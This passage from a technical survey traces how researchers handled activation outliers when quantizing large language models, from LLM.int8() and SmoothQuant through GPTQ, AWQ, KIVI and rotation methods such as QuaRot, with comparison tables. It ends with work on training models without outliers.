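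| C4 perplexity | 125M | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 25.65 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, row-wise | 30.93 | 15.24 | 14.13 | 16.49 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, one scale per matrix | 56.66 | 14.76 | 13.49 | 13.94 |
| Zeropoint, vector-wise | 25.72 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
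| Absmax, row-wise, with decomposition | 30.76 | 14.65 | 13.25 | 12.46 |
| LLM.int8() (absmax, vector-wise, with decomposition) | 25.83 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

In the 13-billion-parameter model, plain absmax scaling adds 6.63 to the perplexity. Row-wise scaling removes 2.59 of that, or 39%. Adding the decomposition removes another 4.03, or 61%, and leaves a difference of 0.01. By this measure, isolating the outliers reduces perplexity more than finer scaling does, and no other method in the table returns the largest model to its full-precision perplexity.

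Zeropoint scaling comes close, however. With vector-wise scales it reaches 13.47, removing 85% of the damage without identifying any outlier dimension. Even with one scale per matrix it removes 78%. It works because the values in most outlier dimensions are either all negative or all positive. If a matrix has values from −60 to 3, absmax scaling reserves half of its whole numbers for positive values up to 60, which never occur, and has steps of 60/127, or 0.47. Zeropoint scaling spreads the same whole numbers over the actual range and has steps of 63/254, or 0.25. Once the decomposition has removed the outliers, this advantage disappears, and both kinds of scaling reach 12.45. The offset also makes multiplication take more computation. On chips without a special instruction for it, the product of two shifted numbers expands into four terms.

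The split of 39% and 61% depends on the order in which the parts are added. The table has no row for decomposition with a single scale per matrix, which might do very well. After the decomposition, no remaining activation exceeds 6, so one scale for all of them would have steps of at most 0.05. If steps that small were enough, finer scaling of the activations would get almost none of the credit.

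How much each component contributes also depends on the model. Row-wise scaling removes 91% of the perplexity increase from quantization at 125 million parameters, but does slightly worse than plain absmax at 2.7 billion. With the decomposition, separate scales for the weight columns make almost no difference at 13 billion parameters but lower perplexity from 30.76 to 25.83 at 125 million. In the largest OPT models, vector-wise absmax scaling alone performs at chance, so the decomposition must account for nearly all of the recovery. The paper reports no zeropoint results for those models, so it is unclear whether an offset would also have prevented the failure.

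Plain absmax scaling more than triples the perplexity of the smallest model, which has 125 million parameters, a far larger loss than at any other size. This doesn't fit the idea that 8-bit rounding only becomes a serious problem at 6.7 billion parameters. The 125-million model also has large outliers, with a median of −23 for the most common one, though at only 22% of token positions.

### Half the memory, but rarely more speed

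LLM.int8() shrank BLOOM by a factor of 1.96. A server with eight consumer GPUs of 24 GB each could now hold OPT-175B or BLOOM, whereas at 16 bits the largest model it could hold was OPT-66B. A desktop machine with four such GPUs could run OPT-66B instead of OPT-30B. Dettmers and colleagues released the method in an open-source library, bitsandbytes, and built it into Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used program for running open models. Users could load a 16-bit model and have the software convert it to 8 bits immediately.

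LLM.int8() speeds up only large multiplications, because selecting columns, scaling, rounding and adding the two results all take time. The table gives the speed of the first feed-forward multiplication relative to 16 bits, for models with the dimensions of the GPT-3 family. Values below 1 mean that 8-bit multiplication was slower.

| Model size | Hidden dimensions | Bare 8-bit multiplication | With vector-wise scaling | LLM.int8() |
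|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest GPT-3 | 768 | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2.7B | 2,560 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| 6.7B | 4,096 | 1.67 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| 13B | 5,140 | 2.13 | 1.59 | 1.22 |
| 175B | 12,288 | 2.29 | 2.00 | 1.81 |

At 6.7 billion parameters, the decomposition turns an 18% speed gain into a 14% loss. Dettmers and colleagues considered this tolerable because models of that size fit on most GPUs anyway.

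Complete models ran no faster with LLM.int8(), even at the largest size. On eight A100 GPUs, BLOOM took 239 milliseconds per token at 16 bits and 253 with LLM.int8(). In principle 8-bit weights halve that time, but the test machines had to pass data between GPUs, which takes the same time at any precision, and the code for the decomposition was not well optimized. However, LLM.int8() allowed the model to run on three GPUs instead of eight, at 247 milliseconds per token, so an operator with eight GPUs could serve more than twice as many users.

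### Finer groups instead of separate outliers

Two other teams working on the same problem had published in June 2022. They used finer-grained quantization instead of isolating outlier dimensions, and aimed to speed up inference as well as reduce memory use.

Yao and colleagues at Microsoft had plotted the activations of a GPT-3-style model with 350 million parameters, token by token. In the last layer, the range of a token's activations varied from about 8 to about 35, so a single fixed scale could not suit every token. Their method, ZeroQuant, computes a new scale for each token as the model runs and splits each weight matrix into groups with separate scales. They also merged the rounding into the preceding operation, which avoids an extra memory access.

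On the 350-million-parameter model, ordinary 8-bit quantization raised perplexity from 21.5 to 26.2, while ZeroQuant kept it at 21.7. With ZeroQuant, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J's perplexity rose from 10.35 to 10.51, and the model ran 3.67 times as fast as at 16 bits. BLOOM had gained no speed under LLM.int8(). This suggests that careful software engineering mattered a great deal for speed, although the two tests used different models and hardware.

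When Yao and colleagues used ZeroQuant to quantize everything in GPT-NeoX-20B to 8 bits, accuracy fell significantly. They examined the weights and activations and traced the loss to the input to self-attention. With that input left in 16 bits, the model averaged 50.4 on 19 tasks, against 50.5 for the original. It also fitted on one GPU instead of two and produced its output in 25 milliseconds instead of 65.

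Dettmers and colleagues credit ZeroQuant with quantizing a 20-billion-parameter model without loss, but they don't mention that part of it stayed in 16 bits. The ZeroQuant team suspected that self-attention is especially sensitive in very large models but had no other open model of that size to check. LLM.int8() suggests a more specific explanation. Attention inputs are among the places where outlier dimensions occur, and giving each token its own scale doesn't help when most tokens share the outlier. Dividing the weights into finer groups doesn't help either, because the outliers are in the activations.

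The other method, nuQmm, came from researchers at Naver and POSTECH in South Korea, who later renamed it *LUT-GEMM* (2022). It quantizes only the weights, in groups, and replaces much of the multiplication with values looked up in precomputed tables. The activations keep their full precision, so their outliers do no harm. The original version covered models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. In a later version, the team ran OPT-175B with 3-bit weights on a single GPU and generated tokens 2.1 times as fast as with OPTQ, which converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

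By the end of summer 2022, engineers could handle activation outliers in two ways. They could multiply the outliers separately in 16-bit precision, or compress only the weights and leave the activations unchanged. SmoothQuant added a third method in November, which shifts part of the outliers' magnitude into the weights.

### What the outliers might be for

The paper shows that models need their outlier dimensions but doesn't explain what they do. Dettmers proposed an explanation in a blog post that he described as more speculative than the paper. He thinks transformers have two streams of processing, one that builds up features to explain the input and another that uses the outlier dimensions to remove features that are irrelevant in context.

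His example shows how this could work. Suppose one hidden dimension is close to −60 for every token, and all other values are small. The next weight matrix multiplies that dimension by 1 for an output it should suppress and by −1 for an output it should keep. The first output is then near −60 and the second near +60, because the other dimensions contribute little. A softmax then turns the first into practically zero. Because the large value always sits in the same dimension and has the same sign, every layer can use it to select which outputs to suppress.

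Dettmers also reported that attention became very sparse around the shift at 6.7 billion parameters, with a few tokens receiving almost all of the attention weight. In the feed-forward networks, by contrast, engineers could delete about 30% of the weights without serious harm before the shift but well under 5% after it. He concluded that researchers shouldn't generalize from models below 6.7 billion parameters to larger ones.

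The zeroing experiments are compatible with this account, since attention became less concentrated when the outliers were removed. But they don't test it, because a model that used the same dimensions for something else, such as letting attention heads do nothing, would probably show much the same effect. The example does explain why outliers should be one-sided and stay in one place, which a theory of random side effects would not.

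### Is 6.7 billion parameters a threshold?

The most serious challenge came from Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere, in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023). They had noticed that BLOOM-176B lost much less performance under simple 8-bit quantization than OPT-175B, which is nearly the same size. If size alone produced outliers, quantization should have badly degraded both models.

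They trained a series of 6-billion-parameter models that shared an architecture and differed only in training settings. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered task scores by 0.09% with strong weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and by 1.36% with weak weight decay. The 16-bit number format used in training also mattered. The fp16 format uses 5 bits for the exponent and bf16 uses 8, so bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes. At the same moderate weight decay, quantization lowered the fp16 model's scores by 1.73% and did not lower the bf16 model's. Rounding errors in an example layer were 6.9 times as large in an fp16 model as in its bf16 counterpart. This fits the puzzle they started from, since BLOOM used bf16 in training and OPT used fp16.

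They then used the best settings to train a model with 52 billion parameters. Its average score over eight tasks was 77.31 at 16 bits and 77.39 when quantized to 8 bits with plain vector-wise absmax, the scheme that had failed on OPT.

None of Ahmadian and colleagues' models had an outlier dimension by Dettmers's criteria, partly because those criteria use a fixed magnitude threshold of 6, regardless of the typical size of a model's activations. When they instead counted values more than four standard deviations above a token's mean, they found seven outlier dimensions in their final 6-billion-parameter model, which still lost only half a point at 8 bits. The outliers in Meta's models were well beyond four standard deviations, and up to 20 times as large as anything in the other dimensions.

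The 52-billion-parameter model is a counterexample to the claim that large transformers must develop harmful outliers. The controlled experiments are weaker evidence about the cause, because none of the 6-billion-parameter variants lost more than 1.73%, while OPT-66B lost about 42% on three of the tasks. They showed which settings make things somewhat worse but did not reproduce the collapse. Ahmadian and colleagues stopped these runs early, at 75,000 steps, and saw the damage grow during training, so longer runs might have shown larger differences.

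Later results also count against size as the explanation for outliers. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model, just above the supposed threshold, in which a changed layer design kept outliers small and matched the loss of the standard design. *S2D* (2026) compares three image models with the same architecture and size: CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Outliers grew from each model to the next as the amount of training increased, although the models also differ in other ways, such as their training objective.

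The figure of 6.7 billion is therefore best understood as applying to a few models from Meta. Dettmers and colleagues partly anticipated this by pointing to perplexity instead of size. But perplexity doesn't seem to determine whether harmful outliers appear either. Cohere's largest model very probably predicts text better than Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model, and it has no harmful outliers.

### From 8 bits to 4

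It is unclear how many people still run LLM.int8() in 2026, but the case for choosing it had weakened by 2024. Its main benefit was saving memory, and 4-bit weights take up half as much memory as 8-bit weights. Dettmers's doctoral thesis, *Accessible Foundation Models* (2024), describes more than 35,000 experiments on which precision makes the best use of a fixed amount of memory, such as whether a model with 60 billion parameters at 4 bits outperforms one with 30 billion at 8 bits. Across five families of models with 19 million to 176 billion parameters, 4-bit precision was the best choice in almost every case.

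These experiments also tested keeping the weights in outlier dimensions at higher precision. This stabilized OPT and another family, Pythia, at 3 bits, where they otherwise broke down. But the 3-bit models that used this method were still worse than 4-bit models that took up the same memory, and at 4 bits the method didn't help. Better number formats and small blocks of 64 to 128 weights with a shared scale helped more. For Pythia, small blocks added a quarter of a bit per weight and improved results about as much as a whole extra bit.

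This doesn't contradict LLM.int8(), because weights are easier to round than activations. Someone running a model alone on a laptop can leave the activations in 16 bits, but a company that serves many users at once has to round them too if it wants faster arithmetic. In that setting, the outliers remained a problem. Dettmers names SmoothQuant among the later methods that built on his analysis of the outliers.

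## 2022 to 2024: rescaling and rotating activations to reach 4 bits

LLM.int8() preserves accuracy by leaving the outlier dimensions in 16 bits, but separating them out takes time. From 2022 to 2024, several groups tried to keep every value in low precision instead. Most of their methods rely on one identity. For a token's activations $x$, a weight matrix $W$ and any invertible matrix $A$,

$$xW = (xA)(A^{-1}W).$$

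The product $(xA)(A^{-1}W)$ equals $xW$, but instead of rounding $x$ and $W$, quantization now rounds $xA$ and $A^{-1}W$, which may be easier to round. A diagonal $A$ rescales each hidden dimension by its own factor. An orthogonal $A$ rotates the vector, which mixes its dimensions without changing its length. Engineers compute $A^{-1}W$ once, in advance, and can often build $A$ into the preceding layer, so the method adds little or no computation at run time.

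### Taking the scaling factor out of LayerNorm

An early version of the idea came from work on BERT. *Outlier Suppression* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) cites Bondarenko's quantization study and Luo's analysis of positional embeddings as evidence that outliers gather in a few dimensions. Wei and colleagues objected that Bondarenko's grouped scales add computation and leave the outliers in place, so they looked for the cause of the large values. They found that LayerNorm's learned scaling factor $\gamma_j$ had its extremes in the same dimensions as LayerNorm's output. One was dimension 308, which Kovaleva and colleagues had identified from the same parameters in 2021.

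Wei and colleagues therefore removed $\gamma_j$ from LayerNorm, which then computes

$$x'_j = \frac{x_j-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\beta_j}{\gamma_j},$$

and multiplied the next layer's weights for dimension $j$ by $\gamma_j$ instead. BERT also carries LayerNorm's output past the next block on a shortcut, so the software multiplies that copy by $\gamma_j$ separately. With 6-bit rounding, the cosine similarity between one layer's rounded and original activations rose from 0.933 to 0.990. The weights hardly suffered, because they have no outliers in those dimensions for $\gamma_j$ to enlarge further.

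Wei and colleagues combined this with a cap on the largest values. Bondarenko had noticed that separator tokens carry especially large values, and Wei and colleagues tested how many of these could be cut in RoBERTa without losing accuracy. Reducing every value between 10 and 100 to 10 after one non-linear function left accuracy on QNLI at 91.02% and affected only 3% of the tokens. A lower cap reduced accuracy to 85.93%. Their software searches for the cap that changes the model's final output least.

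BERT averaged 83.83 on GLUE at full precision, 83.96 with 8-bit weights and activations, and 81.19 with 6-bit ones. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 74.49 at 6 bits. The abstract overstates the 6-bit result by describing it as full-precision level, since BERT lost 2.6 points and RoBERTa lost 6.8. The method also didn't work on the largest text generators, as SmoothQuant showed with OPT-175B.

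### SmoothQuant: sharing the outlier between activations and weights

In *SmoothQuant* (2022), Xiao, Lin and colleagues at MIT and NVIDIA wanted to use 8-bit arithmetic throughout, at full speed. They started from the outlier problem described by Dettmers, Bondarenko and Wei, and plotted the inputs to one layer of OPT-13B. Some channels (their word for hidden dimensions) had values above 70. Each of these channels had large values for every token, and those values varied little from one token to the next.

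This suggested giving each channel its own scale. In a simulation with OPT-66B, that kept average accuracy on four tasks at 69.4%, against 69.5% at 16 bits, while a scale per token gave 32.9%. But a per-channel scale would have to stay inside the sum that the chip computes in integers. Xiao and colleagues got much the same effect by dividing each channel's activations by a factor $s_j$ before rounding and multiplying the matching weights by it:

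$$s_j = \frac{\max|X_j|^{\alpha}}{\max|W_j|^{1-\alpha}}.$$

Here $X_j$ denotes the activations in channel $j$ on 512 sample sentences, and $W_j$ the weights that multiply them. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how much of the outlier moves into the weights.

If a channel's activations peak at 60 and its weights peak at 0.5, setting $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a factor of $\sqrt{60}/\sqrt{0.5}$, or about 10.95. Dividing the activations by this factor lowers their peak to about 5.5, and multiplying the weights by it raises their peak to about 5.5 as well. For an ordinary channel with an activation peak of 1 and the same weight peak, the factor is about 1.41 and both peaks become about 0.71.

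The outlier channel was 60 times as large as the ordinary one and is now 7.7 times as large. If all activations share one 8-bit scale, the ordinary channel's peak rises from two steps above zero to sixteen. The weights are now harder to round, because the two channels' weights had equal peaks before and now differ by a factor of 7.7. Eight bits are precise enough to handle these differences, but four are not, because the ordinary channel's activation peak would be less than one step above zero.

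The best exponent depends on the model. For OPT-175B, accuracy stayed high only with exponents between about 0.4 and 0.6. Xiao and colleagues used 0.75 for GLM-130B, which has more severe outliers, and 0.85 to 0.9 for the Llama 2 models. The table compares 8-bit methods on OPT-175B by average accuracy on seven tasks and perplexity on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

| Method | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
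|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 66.9% | 10.99 |
| Plain 8-bit rounding | 35.5% | 93,080 |
| ZeroQuant | 35.8% | 84,648 |
| Outlier Suppression | 36.0% | 96,151 |
| LLM.int8() | 66.7% | 11.10 |
| SmoothQuant, fastest setting | 66.8% | 11.17 |

SmoothQuant is no more accurate than LLM.int8(), but it is much faster. OPT-30B took 343 milliseconds to process four passages of 256 tokens at 16 bits, 388 with LLM.int8() and 228 with SmoothQuant, a speedup of 1.51 over 16 bits. In NVIDIA's FasterTransformer, which is built for production use, prompt processing with SmoothQuant was up to 1.56 times as fast as at 16 bits, and decoding was up to 1.42 times as fast. SmoothQuant also let a 530-billion-parameter model run on eight GPUs instead of sixteen at about the same speed.

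Plain 8-bit rounding lowered BLOOM-176B's accuracy by only four points, consistent with the Cohere group's findings. Xiao and colleagues found that outliers were milder in LLaMA models than in OPT and BLOOM.

### GPTQ: 4-bit weights without an account of outliers

A month before SmoothQuant, *GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) had reached 4 bits by quantizing only the weights and leaving the activations in 16 bits. Frantar and colleagues did not consider activations a significant bottleneck when a model generates text one token at a time. They mention outlier dimensions only when describing the earlier LLM.int8().

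Their stated starting point was that existing methods for very large models simply rounded each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ instead chooses the quantized weights $\widehat W$ that change a layer's output least on sample text:

$$\min_{\widehat W}\ \lVert WX - \widehat W X\rVert^2.$$

GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and, after each one, adjusts those it has not yet rounded to make up for the error. Suppose two inputs always have the same value, each has a weight of 0.4, and weights must be whole numbers. The output should be 0.8 times the input, but plain rounding sets both weights to 0, which makes the output 0. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0, adds the missing 0.4 to the second, and rounds the resulting 0.8 to 1, so the output is off by 0.2 times the input instead of 0.8.

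In general, inputs are only partly correlated, and the size of each adjustment depends on the matrix $H = 2XX^\top$. This contains the second derivatives of the error, which is why Frantar and colleagues call the information second-order. After rounding weight $w_q$, the method changes the remaining weights by

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q - \text{round}(w_q)}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,(H^{-1})_{:,q}.$$

The idea comes from Optimal Brain Surgeon, a 1993 method for deciding which weights to delete from a network. Frantar's earlier version for quantization was far too slow for large models, because it chose the best order for quantizing the weights separately for every row of a matrix. GPTQ uses the same order for all rows, because the order turned out to matter little. It also processes 128 columns at a time, and a more stable matrix decomposition keeps numerical errors from building up. Quantizing OPT-175B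 took about four hours on one GPU, with 128 passages of web text as the sample.

GPTQ responds to outliers without needing their locations specified. An error in a single weight counts in proportion to the square of the activations it multiplies, so an error in a dimension with activations of 60 counts 3,600 times as much as the same error in a dimension with activations of 1.

| WikiText perplexity | OPT-175B | BLOOM-176B |
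|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 8.34 | 8.11 |
| 4-bit, plain rounding | 10.54 | 8.37 |
| 4-bit, GPTQ | 8.37 | 8.21 |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 7,300 | 571 |
| 3-bit, GPTQ | 8.68 | 8.64 |

(Xiao and colleagues' figure of 10.99 for the same OPT model at 16 bits comes from a different test set-up, so only the changes within each table are comparable.)

At 3 bits, OPT-175B takes 63 GB and fits on one 80 GB GPU, whereas the 16-bit version needs five. The 3-bit model generated text about 3.25 times as fast on one GPU as the 16-bit model did on five. On a cheaper type of GPU with less memory bandwidth, the 16-bit model took 589 milliseconds per token on eight GPUs and the 3-bit model took 130 on two, a speedup of about 4.5 times. As with other weight-only methods, the speedup comes entirely from reading fewer bytes from memory.

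### AWQ: protecting the weights that meet large activations

Three of the SmoothQuant researchers then turned to weight quantization. In *AWQ* (activation-aware weight quantization), Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) report that their method grew from an observation about which weights matter. They rounded the weights of OPT models to 3 bits, with one scale per 128 weights, but kept 1% of the channels in 16 bits. They tried choosing this 1% by activation size, by weight size and at random.

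| WikiText perplexity | OPT-1.3B | OPT-6.7B | OPT-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 14.62 | 10.86 | 10.13 |
| 3-bit, plain rounding | 119.00 | 23.54 | 46.04 |
| 1% kept, largest activations | 16.91 | 11.39 | 10.43 |
| 1% kept, largest weights | 98.55 | 22.37 | 48.96 |
| 1% kept, random | 109.38 | 24.23 | 42.00 |

Leaving the weights that multiply the largest activations unquantized removed most of the damage from quantization, while choosing weights by their size did little better than choosing at random. Lin and colleagues suggest that large activations carry more important features. But the result would also follow from the simpler fact that any error in a weight is multiplied by its activation.

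A mixture of 3-bit and 16-bit weights is hard to run efficiently on hardware, so AWQ uses the rescaling identity again. It multiplies an important weight by a factor $s$ and divides its activation by $s$. The largest weight in each group of 128 sets the step between available values, and scaling up one weight seldom changes that maximum, so the step usually stays the same. The rounding error therefore stays about the same size, while the activation that multiplies it shrinks by a factor of $s$. Doubling the most important 1% of weights in OPT-6.7B lowered perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Multiplying them by four gave a slightly worse 12.36, because the step grew in 21% of the groups and the other weights in those groups were rounded more coarsely.

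AWQ's final method sets each channel's scaling factor to its average activation magnitude raised to a power between 0 and 1. The software tries 20 exponents and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. SmoothQuant uses nearly the same algebra to make activations easier to round, while AWQ uses it to round the important weights more accurately and leaves the activations in 16 bits.

The next table compares the methods on Llama 2, again with 128 weights sharing each scale. The GPTQ result is the better of those from the original version and a later version that reorders the columns.

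| WikiText perplexity | 7B, 4-bit | 70B, 4-bit | 7B, 3-bit | 70B, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 5.47 | 3.32 | 5.47 | 3.32 |
| Plain rounding | 5.73 | 3.46 | 6.66 | 3.98 |
| GPTQ | 5.63 | 3.42 | 6.42 | 3.86 |
| AWQ | 5.60 | 3.41 | 6.24 | 3.74 |

AWQ has the best score in every column, but at 4 bits its margin over GPTQ is 0.03 or less. Even plain rounding comes within 0.14 of the original on the 70-billion-parameter model, so the small groups account for most of the accuracy there. Knowing which channels have large activations helps mainly at 3 bits. AWQ also depends less on the sample text than GPTQ does. When the sample came from a different kind of document than the test, the perplexity of 3-bit OPT-6.7B rose by 0.5 to 0.6 with AWQ and by 2.3 to 4.9 with GPTQ.

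Lin and colleagues wrote their own inference program, TinyChat, to make generation faster. With one user on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU, Llama-2-7B generated 52 tokens a second in Hugging Face's 16-bit implementation. Merging small operations raised this to 62, still at 16 bits, and 4-bit weights then multiplied the speed by 3.1. Across three model families, the two changes together made generation 2.7 to 3.9 times as fast as in the Hugging Face implementation.

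### A scale per channel for the stored keys

None of these methods for weights shrinks the KV cache. In *KIVI*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) plotted the cache's contents and then reduced it to 2 bits per number. The key vectors had a few channels with very large entries, a pattern Liu and colleagues connected to the findings of Dettmers, Xiao and Lin. The value vectors had no such pattern.

They then compared ways of grouping numbers under a shared scale, with 32 numbers in each group. A group can contain one token's entries in 32 channels, or one channel's entries for 32 tokens. The table gives Llama-2-13B's scores on CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation.

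| Bits | Keys grouped within a | Values grouped within a | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | – | – | 66.37 |
| 4 | token | token | 66.48 |
| 2 | token | token | 52.93 |
| 2 | channel | channel | 2.88 |
| 2 | token | channel | 2.80 |
| 2 | channel | token | 63.53 |

Grouping keys by channel confines the coarse steps caused by an outlier to that channel. At 2 bits, this cut the error in the attention scores to about a fifth. Values benefit from separate scales for each token, for a reason unrelated to outliers. A head's output is a weighted sum over tokens, and a few tokens have nearly all the weight. Separate scales prevent an unimportant token from reducing the precision of an important one, and they made the error in the output 14 times smaller than grouping by channel did.

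Per-channel scales are practical here, although they were not for SmoothQuant, because the chip converts the cache back to higher precision before multiplying. Keys arrive one token at a time, but a channel's group needs 32 tokens, so KIVI keeps up to 128 recent tokens in full precision until it can quantize them together. On Llama-2-7B, it cut peak memory, weights included, by a factor of 2.6. This allowed batches up to four times as large, which raised tokens generated per second by a factor of 2.35 to 3.47.

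At 4 bits, the ordinary grouping by token did not lower the score on this test, so the outliers in the keys only became a problem below 4 bits.

### Rotating the outliers away

*DFRot* (2024) points out that rescaling only moves outliers from the activations to the weights, and that when outliers are very large, no balance between the two works well. Rotation instead spreads an outlier over all the dimensions.

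Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, rotate with Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. For a vector of four numbers, multiplying by such a matrix $H$ gives four sums with different signs, each divided by two:

$$(a,b,c,d)\,H = \tfrac12\,(a+b+c+d,\ \ a-b+c-d,\ \ a+b-c-d,\ \ a-b-c+d).$$

Multiplying (60, 1, −1, 1) by $H$ gives (30.5, 28.5, 30.5, 30.5). The first entry, for example, is half of 60 + 1 − 1 + 1. The squares of the entries add up to 3,603 before and after, so the vector's length is unchanged, but no entry is now much larger than the others. Multiplying by $H$ again restores the original vector.

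With four dimensions the peak only halves, but the benefit grows with the width of the model. In a hidden state with 4,096 dimensions, a single value of 60 adds only 60/√4,096, or about 0.94, to the size of each entry. If the other values have a standard deviation of 1, the largest entry after rotation is probably between 4 and 5. Without rotation, a 4-bit format would need a step of 8.6, which would round all the other values to zero. Rotation reduces the step to about 0.6.

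Ashkboos and colleagues cancel the rotation by multiplying the next weight matrix by the rotation's inverse. They first move normalization's learned scaling factors into the weights, as Wei had done for BERT. Llama's normalization then only divides a vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. The same rotation can therefore be applied to the whole residual stream without adding computation during inference.

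This doesn't work everywhere inside a block. The non-linear function in the feed-forward network acts on each entry separately, so rotating its input would change the result. Ashkboos and colleagues therefore insert a Hadamard transform after the function, which the chip has to compute for each token. They do the same in parts of attention, including the keys. For 4,096 dimensions, a fast algorithm computes the transform in about 49,000 operations, compared with 17 million for an ordinary matrix multiplication.

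QuaRot's techniques came from compression research. Ashkboos and colleagues describe it as an extension of SliceGPT, a pruning method that showed how rotations cancel between layers. They say they took the idea of making large entries less prominent from QuIP, a method for quantizing weights. They cite Dettmers, Wei and Xiao for the fact that outliers make activations hard to quantize. The rotation is a Hadamard matrix with randomly flipped signs. It would spread out a large value in any dimension, so it needs no information about where the outliers are. Ashkboos's previous method, QUIK, used sample text to find the outlier dimensions and kept them in higher precision.

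QuaRot stores and multiplies weights and activations in 4 bits, and also stores the KV cache in 4 bits. It uses GPTQ to round the weights and plain rounding for everything else. Llama-2-70B's WikiText perplexity rose by at most 0.47, and the model kept 99% of its accuracy on other tasks. Prompt processing ran up to 3.33 times as fast as at 16 bits, for a batch of 64 prompts with 2,048 tokens each. Memory use during decoding fell by a factor of 3.89. At 6 and 8 bits, plain rounding after rotation caused no loss and needed no sample text.

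Some rotations work better than others. According to *DFRot*, random Hadamard matrices gave better results in QuaRot than other random rotations. SpinQuant and OSTQuant later trained the rotation matrix for each model.

### When 16-bit activations are enough

GPTQ and AWQ are W4A16 methods, while QuaRot and SpinQuant aim at W4A4. *SpinQuant* (2024) reports results for a 70-billion-parameter model that show where handling the outliers becomes necessary. Weights have 4 bits throughout. The KV cache has 8 bits in the W4A8 columns and 16 bits in the W4A4 columns.

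| Method | Accuracy, W4A8 | Perplexity, W4A8 | Accuracy, W4A4 | Perplexity, W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ | 71.6 | 4.3 | 35.5 | about 2,000,000 |
| SpinQuant, no Hadamard transforms | 72.2 | 3.7 | 61.0 | 7.3 |
| SpinQuant, with Hadamard transforms | 72.7 | 3.5 | 71.0 | 3.8 |

With 8-bit activations, GPTQ is about one point behind. With 4-bit activations it fails completely, even though the weights have the same number of bits, while the full version of SpinQuant loses less than two points. GPTQ can compensate for errors in the weights because it knows them in advance, but it can't do this for the rounding errors in the activations, which change with every token. The 61.0 in the middle row suggests that learned rotations alone are not enough and that the transforms inside the blocks matter a good deal at 4 bits.

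A single user would gain almost nothing from W4A4. Lin and colleagues timed an older 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on an RTX 4090. Processing a 200-token prompt took 10 milliseconds, while generating 20 tokens, which is memory-bound, took 310 milliseconds. Ashkboos and colleagues were focused on processing long prompts.

W4A4 also reduces quality more. On Llama-2-70B, AWQ adds 0.09 to the perplexity, while QuaRot adds at most 0.47. The comparison is rough because the set-ups differ in other ways, including the 4-bit cache.

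The weight-only methods spread quickly. By 2024, according to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face's Transformers, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the open-source server vLLM, and services from Google and Amazon had adopted AWQ. *On-Device Qwen2.5* (2025) used it to run a language model on a small board whose memory delivers only 19.2 GB a second, about a fiftieth of the RTX 4090's bandwidth. GPTQ was still a standard point of comparison in *G$^2$PTQ* (2026), four years after its release. For W4A4, number formats such as MXFP4 and NVFP4, which give each small block of values its own scale, are now used either instead of rotations or together with them.

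## 2023 to 2026: why outliers form, and models trained without them

Rescaling and rotation deal with outliers after training has produced them. From 2023 onwards, several groups tried to train models that never develop outliers, which meant finding out what causes them. They had to explain both outlier dimensions, which have large values for many tokens, and massive activations, which are single enormous values at one or a few tokens. Later experiments showed that either can largely disappear while the other remains, although researchers had often treated them as one phenomenon.

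### Attention heads that do nothing

A softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to one, so the head has to distribute its full weight even when the text doesn't contain the pattern it has learned to detect. It can still leave the residual stream almost unchanged by putting nearly all of that weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Bondarenko and colleagues suggested in 2021, on thin evidence, that outliers help heads do this, and Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort made a much stronger case in *Quantizable Transformers* (2023).

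They recorded every value more than six standard deviations from the mean at the output of BERT's feed-forward network in layers 10 and 11. More than 97% of these values were at separators, full stops and commas. The dimension with the most outliers corresponded to one particular attention head. In several example texts, that head put most or nearly all of its attention weight on the same kinds of token, which had small value vectors. Similarly, an image model's outliers were mostly on uninformative patches, such as background, and a head in the next layer attended to those patches.

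Their explanation for why this requires large values starts with the softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. For a head to put 99.9% of its weight on the separator in a 128-token text, the separator's score must exceed the others by ln(127 × 999), or about 11.8. Each further tenfold cut in the remaining weight adds another 2.3 to this gap. LayerNorm makes such gaps harder to produce because it rescales the hidden state before the head computes its scores, so the feed-forward network in the previous layer must produce a very large value. Since the unwanted weights never reach zero, training keeps widening the gap and the outliers keep growing.

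If this is right, giving heads an easier way to do nothing should prevent outliers. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two ways. Clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off what falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,\text{softmax}(x)+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big).$$

With $\gamma = -0.03$ and $\zeta = 1$, every attention weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero, and a clipped weight produces no gradient during training. Gated attention instead multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, which a tiny added network computes from the token's hidden state. In BERT, the gates add less than 0.009% to the model's size.

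They trained models from scratch with each version and then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives the largest value in the output of the attention layers and the perplexity before and after rounding.

| Model | Attention | Largest value | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, W8A8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 109M | ordinary | 735 | 4.49 | 1,294 |
| BERT, 109M | clipped softmax | 21.5 | 4.39 | 4.52 |
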